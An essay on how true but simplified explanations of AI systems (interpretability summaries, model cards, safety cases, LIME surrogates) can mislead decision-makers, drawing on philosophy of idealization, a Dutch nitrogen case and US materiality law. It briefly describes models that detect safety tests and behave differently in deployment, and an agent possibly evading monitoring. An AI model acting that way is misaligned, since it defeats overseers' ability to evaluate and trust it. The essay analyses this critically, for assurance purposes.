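# When a simplified explanation of an AI system becomes misleading

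## What simplified explanations leave out and how a true one can mislead

A simplified explanation of an AI system omits or distorts some of what people know about the system to make the explanation usable. Officials, executives, auditors and customers usually rely on such explanations to make decisions about AI, because few of them have the time or training to read the underlying evidence. Much of what is left out would not affect their decisions, but some of it would, and they often cannot tell which from the explanation alone.

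Anyone explaining a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has to simplify. The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which a training process adjusts automatically. Kimi, the AI service of the Chinese company Moonshot, announced K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Someone who read one of them a second would finish in about 89,000 years and still not know what the model does, because that also depends on the prompt, the text a user gives it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) points out that removing a comma from the prompt can change a model's output, and that the same prompt can produce different outputs on two runs.

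There is also a mathematical reason why a simplified explanation cannot match an AI system everywhere. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats the system and its explanation as two functions from inputs to outputs, *f* and *g*, and measures the complexity *K* of each by the length of the shortest program that computes it. Suppose the explanation is simpler, so that *K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*). If *g* matched *f* on every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *f* could be no more complex than *g*. The explanation must therefore differ from the system on at least one input. (A page of prose is not literally a function, but a reader turns it into one by using it to predict what the system will do.) The difference could be tiny, however, or occur only on inputs that no user will ever type. Rao also shows that an explanation of a system's behaviour in one region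 of inputs can be much simpler than a general one and still be accurate there. Every usable explanation is therefore partial, and its readers need to know whether it is wrong about the cases they will encounter.

### Four documents

Decision-makers meet simplified explanations mostly in four kinds of document.

- An interpretability summary is an account of what happens inside a model. Researchers who study the model's internal computation write it, sometimes with another model's help. Safety staff and outside auditors read it to decide whether they can rely on the model's behaviour or have to change or monitor it.
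- A model card or system card is a developer's published report on a model's intended uses, test results, limits and safeguards. Customers, researchers and regulators read it, and a customer may decide from it whether the model suits a particular job.
- A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer writes it, and its own leadership, independent reviewers or a regulator read it before deciding whether a release goes ahead.
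- A policy briefing is a short account of the evidence for people who make rules. Civil servants, advisers or outside experts write it, and ministers and legislators use it to decide on laws and budgets.

The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, which requires the case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a version for the most capable AI models, in which the developer typically prepares the case before a major decision and an independent third party reviews it.

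A chart from an interpretability study may also go into a model card, and from there into a safety case as evidence that people understand the system. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, an essay on AI assurance, raises concerns about this route because a weak explanation then supports an argument whose readers never see how weak the explanation is.

### Faithful, plausible and misleading

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the system. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) therefore distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately reflect the process by which the model reached its output, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. A program trained on explanations that people wrote will produce text that sounds like a human explanation, whatever the model was actually doing. An explanation could also conceivably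 be faithful without being plausible. Some systems turn a model's internal activity into text and then try to reconstruct the activity from that text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the possibility that such text could allow the reconstruction but use words as a private code no human can read.

Nobody can judge an explanation's faithfulness just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They worry most about cases like one in which a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also think perfect faithfulness is probably unachievable, and would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular use.

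Their paper uses an invented example to show that an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. A system highlights the words that supposedly led to its answer, but it actually highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better with the highlights than without them because highlighted punctuation is a sign of a wrong answer, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. The system helps someone who only wants to know whether to accept an answer, but it is useless to an engineer who wants to know which words drove the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats this kind of usefulness as a separate quality and calls it utility.

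It makes sense to call an explanation misleading if it leads a competent reader who relies on it to a conclusion or choice that the fuller evidence does not support, even if every sentence in it is true. A false explanation isn't necessarily misleading. For example, physicists predict the behavior of thin gases well by treating gas particles as if they did not interact, which is an idealization, or deliberate distortion. An explanation can also be misleading under this definition even if the writer did not intend to deceive anyone.

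The word "competent" excludes misreadings that a careful person in the reader's position would avoid. Which misreadings those are depends on the reader's position. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a doctor may spot flawed reasoning in a medical explanation that a layperson finds convincing. Similarly, a model card can be adequate for machine-learning engineers but mislead the official who buys software for a hospital.

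*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how often models' explanations of their own behaviour mislead. Five models tried to predict another model's behaviour with the help of that model's explanations. An explanation counted as highly misleading if it led all five to the wrong prediction. This happened with about 7% of explanations from leading models and about 15% of those from two small ones. The predictors were all models, and people may well be misled by different explanations.

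Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, showed 50 participants a map of several routes with their travel times and asked them to pick one. An AI agent then recommended a route, typically a longer one, and the participants picked again. One agent gave a long, entirely truthful explanation about distance, topography and traffic signals that added no information about the routes. Another agent compared its route only with slower ones. Both agents changed people's choices more than 43% of the time. When the researchers kept the bad recommendation but replaced the explanation with a plain table of routes ranked by speed, the figure fell to 10.7%. The table differed from the two agents in several ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of the explanations alone. Still, true or half-true statements led many participants to a worse choice, even though they could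 see the travel times throughout.

### Five ways a true account misleads

The simplest way a true explanation can mislead is by leaving out a condition it depends on. For example, a developer might report that its model refused 99% of harmful requests without mentioning that a separate filter was switched on during testing. A customer who runs the model without the filter will see many more harmful requests succeed. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* gives a medical example. One common technique explains a prediction by fitting a simple stand-in model to the original model's behaviour around a single patient. A chart made this way might give two biomarkers as the main reasons for a high risk score, when their effect in the original model depends on the patient's age. A doctor who applies the chart to an older patient may draw the wrong conclusion.

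An average can hide large differences between cases. A company's moderation model classifies 95% of posts correctly, but it gets 98% right in English, which makes up nine-tenths of the traffic, and 68% right in all other languages. Anyone planning to use the model in Indonesia needs the 68% figure and cannot work it out from the 95%. Similarly, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations scored lowest on a set of moral dilemmas and highest on a set of diabetes cases, so an overall score would be a poor guide for someone relying on a model's account of its moral choices.

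A simplified explanation can also mislead by stretching a result beyond what anyone tested. Suppose testers watch an AI agent through tasks of up to an hour and see no attempt to get around monitoring. A briefing then says that the agent does not evade monitoring, and a government department might let it run unattended for a week. This is harder to fix than a missing condition. The developer with the filter knows about it and can mention it in half a sentence, but nobody knows what the agent does on the second day. This mistake is easy to make with some explanation methods. Gradient methods, for example, calculate how a model's output would respond to a slight change in each part of one input. They are exact at that input but may be a poor guide to inputs that are even a little different.

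An explanation can fit every observed case and still name the wrong cause. Suppose a model behaves well in every safety test and a summary credits its training in honesty, when the model actually detects the tests and behaves differently in ordinary use. Each reported observation is true, but the explanation is false. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for an expert report to governments, some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe a more everyday case, in which a language model may still predict the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses sentiment. An explanation that pointed to the word "awful" would have fit the original text. Testing more texts that contained "awful" would not have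 exposed the error, but removing the word would.

The remaining way a true explanation can mislead is by being more precise than the evidence supports. A safety case reports that attacks on a model's safeguards succeed 0.71% of the time. That figure comes from one success in 140 attempts, which is consistent with any true rate from about 0.02% to 3.9% (a 95% confidence interval). Readers are not good at discounting such precision. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes a study in which participants watched three robots cross a field of boulders and lava. The robots behaved identically, but one "explained" itself by displaying unlabelled numbers. Participants with and without a background in AI put unwarranted faith in those numbers, and the group with the background rated this robot the hardest to understand but also more intelligent.

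### Why harm does not require intent

*When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) sorts deceptive explanations by intent. Unintentional deception comes from the limits of a particular explanation method or from human factors. Intentional deception works through fabrication, concealment or manipulation. In a grey area between the two, someone knows a method's limits and wilfully ignores or exploits them. A developer who knows about the filter and reuses the 99% in a sales brochure because it is the best number available would belong in this grey area. Tekkesinoglu argues that auditors and regulators have trouble distinguishing such misuse from a good-faith choice of method.

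"Unintentional deception" is a slightly odd phrase, since people normally reserve "deception" for something deliberate. "Misleading" covers both deliberate and unintended cases, and the writer's intent makes little difference to the reader. A hospital that buys the model because of the 99% figure faces the same harmful outputs whether the writer lied, forgot the filter or never knew about it. Ehsan and Riedl presented their robot's numbers in good faith and did not expect them to raise anyone's trust. They call such unintended effects explainability pitfalls, and add that a dishonest designer who knows of a pitfall can use it as a trap. Often the harm has no single cause, and *Why Do Explanations Fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) attributes it to several overlapping failures.

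Intent is even harder to establish when a language model writes the summary. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) classifies deception by language models into fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion, such as citing a real source out of context, and says each can occur with or without a goal behind it. Current benchmarks overwhelmingly test for fabrication. Most of the five ways above involve omission or distortion, so a checker who looked only for invented facts would miss them.

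Intent matters for deciding whom to punish, but someone who has to judge an explanation before acting on it needs tests that work without knowing the writer's motives. There are three such tests. Decision-relevance tests whether an explanation keeps everything that would change the reader's choice. Counterfactual fidelity tests whether it correctly predicts what the system would do if the system's inputs, internal state or circumstances changed. Robustness to cross-examination tests whether it survives questions chosen by an informed critic once the writer can no longer change it.

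## Which distortions an explanation may contain

An explanation can contain false statements and still serve its readers well, though philosophers disagree about how that is possible. According to *Abstraction, Explanation, and Effective Field Theories* (2025), Carl Hempel, an influential twentieth-century philosopher of science, explicitly rejected the idea that falsehoods could explain. A strict reading of his requirement that whatever does the explaining be true would rule out a lot of successful science, since physicists assume frictionless planes, economists perfectly rational agents, and biologists infinite populations. It would also rule out nearly every usable explanation of an AI system.

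If some falsehoods are acceptable, we need a way to tell which. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) looks for one by comparing two idealizations: the ideal gas law, which works, and a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which caused a political dispute.

### Why the gas law passes

The ideal gas law, *pV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas (*R* is a constant). It treats gas particles as if they did not interact, though they do. The law still explains why a balloon swells as it rises and the pressure around it falls.

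Sullivan's account of why this is acceptable comes from the philosopher Michael Strevens. He thinks a good explanation isolates the difference-makers, the factors that would change the outcome if they changed, and may distort only the other factors. A factor makes a difference if the rest of the description no longer entails the outcome once that factor is removed. The falling air pressure makes a difference because nothing else in the description would make the balloon swell, whereas the forces between particles don't, because the balloon would swell almost exactly as much without them. The false assumption that these forces don't exist even helps, because it shows that they are irrelevant, which a more accurate equation would hide.

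Physicists can calculate how good "almost exactly" is. The virial equation adds the missing interactions back in, one term at a time:

*pV*/*nRT* = 1 + *B*/*v* + *C*/*v*² + …

Here *v* is the volume that one mole of the gas occupies, *B* represents interactions between pairs of particles, and *C* represents interactions among three. The ideal gas law keeps only the 1. For carbon dioxide at room temperature, *B* is about −0.12 litres per mole. At atmospheric pressure a mole fills about 25 litres, so the first correction is about half a percent. At ten atmospheres it fills about 2.5 litres, so the correction is about 5%. For nitrogen, the error at ten atmospheres is about 0.2%.

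The pressure at which the gas law stops passing Strevens's test depends on the gas, the temperature and how large an error the user can accept. A 5% error would not spoil an explanation of why balloons swell, but it would matter to someone who sells compressed gas by the kilogram. Sullivan gives no figure, and says only that the law fails in conditions such as high pressure, where physicists need another law, such as the van der Waals equation.

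### Why the nitrogen model failed

Nitrogen from traffic and livestock damages protected habitats, so building a road or barn in the Netherlands may require a permit. The application includes a calculation of where the project's nitrogen will land. According to Sullivan, the Dutch health institute RIVM saved computation by assuming that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much blame on farms, and the assumption was later dropped.

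*Verkenning afstandsgrens project-specifieke depositieberekeningen* (Roest, van der Maas and colleagues, 2021), RIVM's own report, describes the Dutch 5 km limit as a policy choice, not a technical necessity. The limit applied to permits for individual projects but not to RIVM's national monitoring, which followed traffic emissions across the whole country. The infrastructure minister defended it in a written answer to parliament (Schonis, Van der Graaf and Van Nieuwenhuizen Wijbenga, 2020), arguing that nobody can meaningfully trace deposits to one particular project when they are more than a few kilometres from the road.

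She had a point, at least about any single patch of land. Traffic emits nitrogen mainly as nitrogen oxides. In an example from Roest and colleagues, over 1,700 times as much of this pollutant lands on a hectare 50 metres from the source as on one 5 km away. Someone who cares only about the meadow beside the road can ignore what lands farther away. But there are far more distant hectares, and only about 6% of the nitrogen oxides land within 5 km. If a road emitted 1,000 kg of nitrogen a year, the permit calculation would count about 60 kg and leave out the other 940. For a farm that emitted the same amount, mostly as ammonia, the calculation had no distance limit.

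The long-range spread of road nitrogen therefore matters little when explaining what happens to the meadow, but hugely when comparing roads with farms. By Strevens's rule, the same distortion is acceptable in the first explanation but not in the second. The distance limit was arguably even applied to the wrong source. According to Pig Business' *Commissie-Hordijk*, an official committee thought that if any source deserved a limit, it was farms, because more of their ammonia lands nearby.

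In January 2021 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, found that the minister had not properly explained the difference in treatment (Raad van State, *Minister I&W moet stikstofgevolgen tracébesluit ViA15 beter motiveren*, 2021). The government then chose a 25 km limit for every kind of source, which Van Nieuwenhuizen Wijbenga announced to parliament in *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2021). The court has since upheld the limit, according to Agraaf's *Afkapgrens van 25 kilometer voor stikstofneerslag blijft overeind*.

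The new limit is also false, since only 11% of the nitrogen oxides and 27% of the ammonia land within 20 km. It still leaves out more of a road's nitrogen than of a farm's. But the comparison is much fairer than under the old rule, which counted only 6% of a road's nitrogen and set no limit for farms.

### Useful falsehoods

Strevens's rule is fairly strict, and some philosophers think scientists are right to break it. Angela Potochnik uses the example of vampire bats, which share blood from their hunts with hungry neighbours. Biologists explain how this habit could evolve with a model in which the bat population is infinite and reproduces asexually. The real population's size and sexual reproduction affect how it evolves, so the model distorts difference-makers. Potochnik defends it because including those factors would obscure the pattern biologists want to see, that sharing benefits a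 bat in the long run when others return the favour. She concludes that some idealizations are permanent, in that scientists have no plan to remove them because they serve the purpose at hand. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026) discusses her view alongside Alisa Bokulich's argument that Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom is a fiction but still gives a genuine explanation.

Catherine Elgin calls such representations "true enough". Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, summarise her as holding that whether a representation is acceptable depends on the larger argument, explanation or theory it is part of.

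This accounts for the nitrogen case, where everything depended on the purpose. It also gives a writer more freedom than Strevens would, which is easy to abuse. A developer who has left something awkward out of a model card can nearly always think of a purpose for which the omission was harmless. The purpose constrains the writer only if somebody states it before deciding what to leave out.

### The case against explaining opaque models

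Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against using after-the-fact explanations of opaque models when the stakes are high. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because an explanation that matched the model completely would make the model redundant. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and its user does not know which ones.

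Rudin argues that a simple stand-in for a model can make almost the same predictions for different reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of its scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. She replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a stand-in that uses race could reproduce the scores of a system that does not. COMPAS might still be unfair, but the stand-in does not show how it works.

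Rudin's alternative is a model simple enough to be its own explanation. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, and Rudin reports that a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts re-arrest equally well. Where such a model exists, it's hard to see why a court should accept any distortion. The argument has less force for large language models, because Rudin makes it mainly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and convictions, and nobody has a comparably simple substitute for a chatbot. People who have to make decisions about a chatbot can rely on a simplified explanation or refuse to use the system, and often they aren't free to refuse.

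### LIME and the defence from science

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of the leading tools of the kind Rudin objects to. LIME explains a single decision, such as a bank's refusal of a loan, in three steps.

1. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, changing some features and keeping others.
2. It runs the opaque model on every copy and records the results.
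3. It fits a simple formula to those results, usually a weighted sum of a few features, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original.

The formula is a surrogate, a simpler stand-in that people use to answer questions about the system. If *f* is the opaque model and *g* the surrogate, LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

Σ *π*(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

The sum runs over the altered copies *z*. The weight *π*(*z*) shrinks as a copy gets less like the original, and Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity. A large error on a copy very unlike the original application therefore adds little to the sum, so the surrogate may be accurate for similar applications and very inaccurate for others.

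Critics say that post-hoc explanations such as LIME yield only "ersatz" understanding, a term that *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports before defending the practice. The philosopher Will Fleisher gave what is probably the best reply in 2022. LIME describes an opaque model as a weighted sum, which it is not, just as physicists describe a gas as particles that do not interact, although they do. In both cases the falsehood makes the account simple enough to follow, signals which details do not matter and shows a pattern that people care about. A loan applicant, for instance, would rather know how small changes to her finances would affect the decision than how the model does its arithmetic. If imperfect fidelity and a difference in inner workings were enough to disqualify an explanation, they would also disqualify the ideal gas law.

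Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts about Christianity from those about atheism, and it classified 94% of the posts outside its training data correctly. They then used LIME, which approximates a classifier's behavior near a given input with a simpler model. It showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. In the training data, 99% of the posts containing that word were in the atheism group. The simpler model did not accurately describe the classifier's calculations, but it identified a real influence on the output that could not be seen from the accuracy figure.

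Sullivan accepts the comparison with science but thinks Fleisher shows only that LIME aims at the right kind of idealization. Whether it succeeds still has to be tested, and the evidence she collects is not encouraging. In one comparison of explanation methods, the best reached nearly 85% agreement with the opaque model, and LIME often scored lower. Other researchers deliberately built models whose explanations hid the most important feature. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, adds that methods like LIME can give different explanations for nearly identical inputs, or for the same input when the sampling is repeated.

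Scientists usually distort the details of particular cases to reach a generalisation, whereas LIME distorts the model's general behaviour to focus on one case. Sullivan wonders whether this is a new practice, perhaps one of "hasty generalization", that would need its own justification. None of this refutes Fleisher's reply to Rudin, which only had to show that falsehood alone is no objection. But citing the gas law cannot justify trusting a particular LIME chart.

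### A loan refusal in four stages

Sullivan's SIDEs framework (short for "Separating Idealization from Deceptive 'Explanations'") divides the evaluation of an idealization into four stages: purpose, idealization practice, ideals and rules, and the explanation that users finally see. An idealization succeeds only if it meets the standard of every stage and the stages fit together.

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to Maria, who has €10,000 of debt and €6,000 in savings. The bank runs LIME and sends her a letter: "We refused your application mainly because of your existing debt."

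The bank should first have decided what the letter was for. The letter could help Maria understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, or show her how to get a loan next time. Each purpose needs different information. To contest the refusal, she might need to know whether her gender counted against her, but knowing that wouldn't help her get a loan next time because she can't act on it.

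The idealization practice is the method of distortion together with its justification, and here the letter runs into trouble. LIME varies debt and savings separately, as if one could change without the other. This is harmless if Maria only wants to understand the model. Suppose that, for applications like hers, the model's score is

620 − 6 × debt + 5 × savings

with both amounts in thousands of euros, and that the bank lends at 600. Maria scores 590. If she owed €2,000 less she would score 602 and get the loan. But if she takes the €2,000 from her savings she will score only 592, and if she spends all her savings on the debt she will reach 596. The letter describes the model correctly, and following it could cost Maria her savings and leave her without a loan.

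Sullivan explains failures like this by separating how an explanation relates to the model from how the model relates to the world. Advice depends on both. Oh and Jin make a similar point about scientists who use AI models to study nature. Scientists check that a model is reliable by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and that an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither check tests how the world produces those outcomes, so even perfect scores on both would not show that the model works the way the world does. Scientists need outside theory or experiments for that, just as Maria's bank needs to take into account that people often pay debts out of savings.

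Ideals are the values that govern the practice, and rules turn them into tests. If the bank falls back on explaining the decision, the ideal is to isolate the factors that made a difference to it, as Strevens recommends. Suppose LIME gave Maria's postcode almost no weight. The bank can remove or change the postcode and run the model again. If she now gets the loan, LIME has distorted something that mattered. Sullivan sets out several formal versions of such rules, with different strengths. For advice, the ideal is a change that Maria can actually make, and testing for that requires a causal model of how the parts of her finances affect one another. According to a survey that Sullivan cites, most methods for generating this kind of advice do not aim for such a model.

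Even when the analysis is sound, the letter can mislead Maria, for example if the bank produces several explanations and sends the one least likely to annoy her. Sullivan wants user studies to check whether people understand what an explanation is for and that it is simplified. A better letter might read: "You would qualify with €2,000 less debt, provided you do not use your savings to pay it off. This is advice and may not cover every reason for our decision." This is less tidy than the original, but it would not lead Maria to empty her savings account.

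### Knowing where an explanation breaks

Users of the gas law can guard against its errors, but Maria has no similar way to guard against errors in her explanation. A physicist can read the pressure off a gauge, look up how large the error is for that gas and switch to a better equation if necessary. Sullivan thinks the law succeeds mainly because its intended audience knows enough physics to see where the idealizations are. Maria's letter does not show whether LIME fitted the bank's model well in her case, and she has no more accurate explanation to turn to.

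*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) accepts distorted explanations as long as people maintain "awareness of departure", meaning that they consciously recognise where and how the explanation diverges from the truth. Rudin finds something close to this awareness missing when she complains that nobody knows which tenth of the explanations is wrong. The two sides disagree more about whether users of AI explanations can ever get that awareness than about whether an explanation may contain falsehoods.

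Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, show mathematically why it does not come with the explanation. They start from all the models that could have made a given decision, *F*(predict), and then keep only those that would also have produced the same explanation, *F*(explain). They call the explanation informative if

Rad(*F*(explain)) < Rad(*F*(predict))

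where Rad is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how flexible a set of functions is (roughly, how well its members can fit random noise). Several popular kinds of explanation fail this test when the model could be arbitrarily complex. The reason is easiest to see with a gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change at one point. Two models could agree that Maria should not get a loan, and agree on the effect of a tiny change in her debt, but give opposite answers if she paid off €100. Without some limit on how abruptly the model can change, the explanation rules out almost nothing about the next case.

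The proof leaves developers two options. They can show that the model meets some condition, for example that its output never changes sharply, or they can state a region in which the explanation holds. Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods would, without either of these, satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Ribeiro and colleagues had already pointed out in 2016 that LIME can estimate how well its surrogate fits nearby cases, and that users could see the estimate.

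In Maria's letter, the bank could add that the advice holds for any debt reduction between €2,000 and €4,000, as long as her income and savings stay the same. To say this honestly, the bank would have to test its model across that whole range, which is more work than producing the chart.

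## Naming the decision and keeping what would change it

Sullivan would have the bank decide what Maria's letter is for before writing it. When the reader has a decision to make, the writer can often state that purpose precisely enough to calculate which facts belong in a summary and how much leaving one out would hurt the decision. The decision-relevance test is based on this idea, and writing a summary that passes it takes four steps.

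1. Name the reader and the options open to her.
2. Find the threshold at which her best option changes.
3. List the known facts that could carry her across it, alone or together.
4. Keep those facts and drop the rest.

### An agent that fails 2% of the time

Suppose a travel company is deciding whether to let an AI agent handle its customers' bookings. Each task it hands to the agent saves €10 of staff time, and each failure costs €200 to put right. If the agent fails at a rate *p*, the average task is worth

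10 − 200*p*

euros. This comes to zero when *p* is 5%, so the agent pays for itself below that rate and loses money above it.

The vendor's summary correctly gives the agent's failure rate as 2%. At that rate, the average task is worth €6, so the company uses the agent for everything. The vendor's test records contain more detail.

| Type of task | Share of use | Failure rate | Value per task |
|---|---|---|---|
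| Short, such as changing a date | 90% | 1% | €8 |
| Long, such as rebooking a trip with several stops | 10% | 11% | −€12 |
| All tasks | 100% | 2% | €6 |

With these figures, the company would use the agent only for short tasks and leave the long ones to its staff. It would gain €8 on 90% of tasks and nothing on the rest, an average of €7.20. Relying on the summary costs it €1.20 per task, or €120,000 a year if it handles 100,000 bookings. A firm that arranges only complicated business trips would expect from the summary to gain €6 per task, but would lose €12.

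A summary is sufficient for a decision if the best choice given the summary is also the best choice given the full evidence. When it isn't, regret measures the shortfall:

*R* = *V*(*a*ₑ) − *V*(*a*ₛ)

Here *a*ₑ is the best choice given the full evidence, *a*ₛ is the best choice given the summary, and *V* is the value of either choice, calculated from the full evidence. Regret is €7.20 − €6 = €1.20 per task for the travel company and €0 − (−€12) = €12 for the firm with only long tasks. It can never be negative, because no choice has a higher *V* than *a*ₑ. Statisticians use "sufficient" more strictly, for a summary that retains everything the data reveal about an unknown quantity. A summary written for a decision can omit much of this information and still lead to the same choice.

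The options matter as much as the threshold. If the company had no way to separate long tasks from short ones, it could only use the agent for every task or for none. Since €6 is better than nothing, the 2% figure would be enough, and the writer could leave out the split.

A reader can work out the most they could lose by relying on an average. The worst case for the travel company would be an agent that always failed on some recognisable 2% of tasks and never failed on the others. Keeping those tasks away from the agent would raise the average gain from €6 to €9.80, so relying on the average can't cost the company more than €3.80 per task. This limit holds only for a buyer whose mix of tasks matches the vendor's tests, so it doesn't apply to the firm with only long tasks.

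### Facts the writer can drop

Suppose half the company's tasks arrive at weekends, and the agent fails 1.5% of the time on weekdays and 2.5% at weekends. The weekend rate is two-thirds higher, but a weekday task is worth €7 and a weekend task €5, so the company should use the agent on both, and leaving out the difference costs it nothing. The difference might only reflect the length of the tasks. If 5% of weekday tasks and 15% of weekend tasks were long, the rates would be exactly 1.5% and 2.5%, and a company that already knew the rates for short and long tasks would learn nothing more from the separate weekday and weekend rates.

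Keeping such facts makes the ones that matter harder to find. *Beware of “Explanations” of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who receives a list of the 100 most important features in the model's decision, even though an extra $200 of income would have got her the loan.

Checking facts one at a time can go wrong, however. Suppose the vendor measured the 2% failure rate with a person checking the agent's work and with customers who wrote in English. The agent would fail 4% of the time without the checker, and 3.5% of the time with customers who wrote in other languages. Both rates are below 5%, so a writer who considered each fact separately would leave both facts out. But if the effects add up, a company with no checker and customers who write in other languages faces a failure rate of 5.5% and should not use the agent.

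### What courts count as material

American securities law has a version of this test. Companies that ask shareholders for their votes may not mislead them by misstating or omitting "material" facts, and in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide which facts are material. TSC and its largest shareholder, National Industries, had asked TSC's shareholders to exchange their shares for National securities. Their statement to shareholders cited an investment bank's favourable opinion, which mentioned a "substantial premium" over market value. At the market prices printed in the statement, owners of TSC's common stock would receive a 22% premium. The statement did not mention that the bank had valued one part of the package, warrants to buy National's shares, at about $3.50 each, while the market price was $5.25. An appeals court calculated that the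 lower figure reduced the premium to 2%.

The appeals court ruled for the shareholder who had sued, holding that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this far too broad, since managers afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would have given the fact real weight when voting. It applied this test to some of the missing facts both separately and together.

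The Court left the question of the warrants to a trial. The companies had argued that TSC's share price rose after news of the deal spread, and that the premium was 14% at the prices on the day they set the terms, even with the warrants at $3.50. The question was hard to settle without knowing the smallest premium shareholders would accept. A shareholder who would accept any gain would vote the same way at 2%, 14% or 22%, but one who wanted at least 10% would refuse at 2% and accept at 14%.

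Legal materiality is easier to prove than a failure of sufficiency. A shareholder need not prove that the missing fact would have changed anyone's vote because, the Court reasoned, nobody can establish that with certainty afterwards. Similarly, the writer of a summary often can't tell beforehand whether a fact would change the reader's choice. She can instead multiply the chance that it would by the value of the change. If there is one chance in ten that a fact would change the travel company's choice, and the better choice is worth €120,000 a year, leaving the fact out costs an average of €12,000 a year, which is enough to justify adding a sentence.

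In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court endorsed a similar weighing for events that may never happen. Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, then accepted a takeover in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. Basic argued that merger talks became material only once the two sides had agreed on price and structure. The Court rejected that rule and held that materiality depended on how probable the merger was and how much it would mean for the company.

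The same weighing applies to rare but expensive failures. Suppose the travel company's agent also deletes customer records in one task out of 2,000, at a cost of €20,000 each time. These accidents add €10 to the average cost of a task and turn the €6 gain into a €4 loss. A writer who left them out because they affect only 0.05% of tasks would omit a fact that changes the decision.

Basic had also relied on the argument that news of tentative talks would mislead investors, who might take a deal for granted. The Court quoted an appeals judge's reply that this "assumes that investors are nitwits". The Court's reasonable investor can handle probabilities, much like the competent reader in the definition of "misleading". The Court also held that a false statement breaks the rule only if the fact it misrepresents is significant, which leaves room for harmless simplifications.

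A fact also doesn't have to be statistically significant to be material. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test* describes a 2011 case in which a drug manufacturer argued that reports of harm were material only if they showed a statistically significant increase in risk. The Court rejected this. The same reasoning applies to AI testing, where samples are often small. Suppose the vendor had tried only 30 long tasks and the agent had failed three, or 10%. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would fail three or more about 19% of the time, so a statistician would not conclude that the true rate was above the threshold. A buyer with only long tasks would still want to know about those three failures before signing.

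### Half-truths and silence

The vendor's 2% figure is what lawyers call a half-truth, a true statement that leaves out a critical qualification. The Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned terminals that stored a fuel oil with about 3% sulphur. An international rule was due to cap sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss it in its public offering documents. In 2018 the company announced that customers had reduced their storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its share price fell around 41%.

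An investor sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which covers false and misleading statements in securities trading. The Court held unanimously that the rule prohibits half-truths but does not cover pure omissions, in which a company says nothing. It illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Telling his parents he had dessert is a half-truth, while not mentioning it is a pure omission.

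Regret doesn't depend on whether the vendor told a half-truth or said nothing. If the travel company would have used the agent for everything even without the vendor's figure, silence costs it the same €1.20 per task. In practice half-truths are probably more dangerous, because a buyer given no failure rate may ask for one, while a buyer told 2% may think the question is settled. But a rule that punishes only half-truths gives a nervous developer a reason to publish less. The investor in *Macquarie* raised a similar worry about companies that hide what regulators require them to disclose. The Court replied that the regulator could still enforce those requirements.

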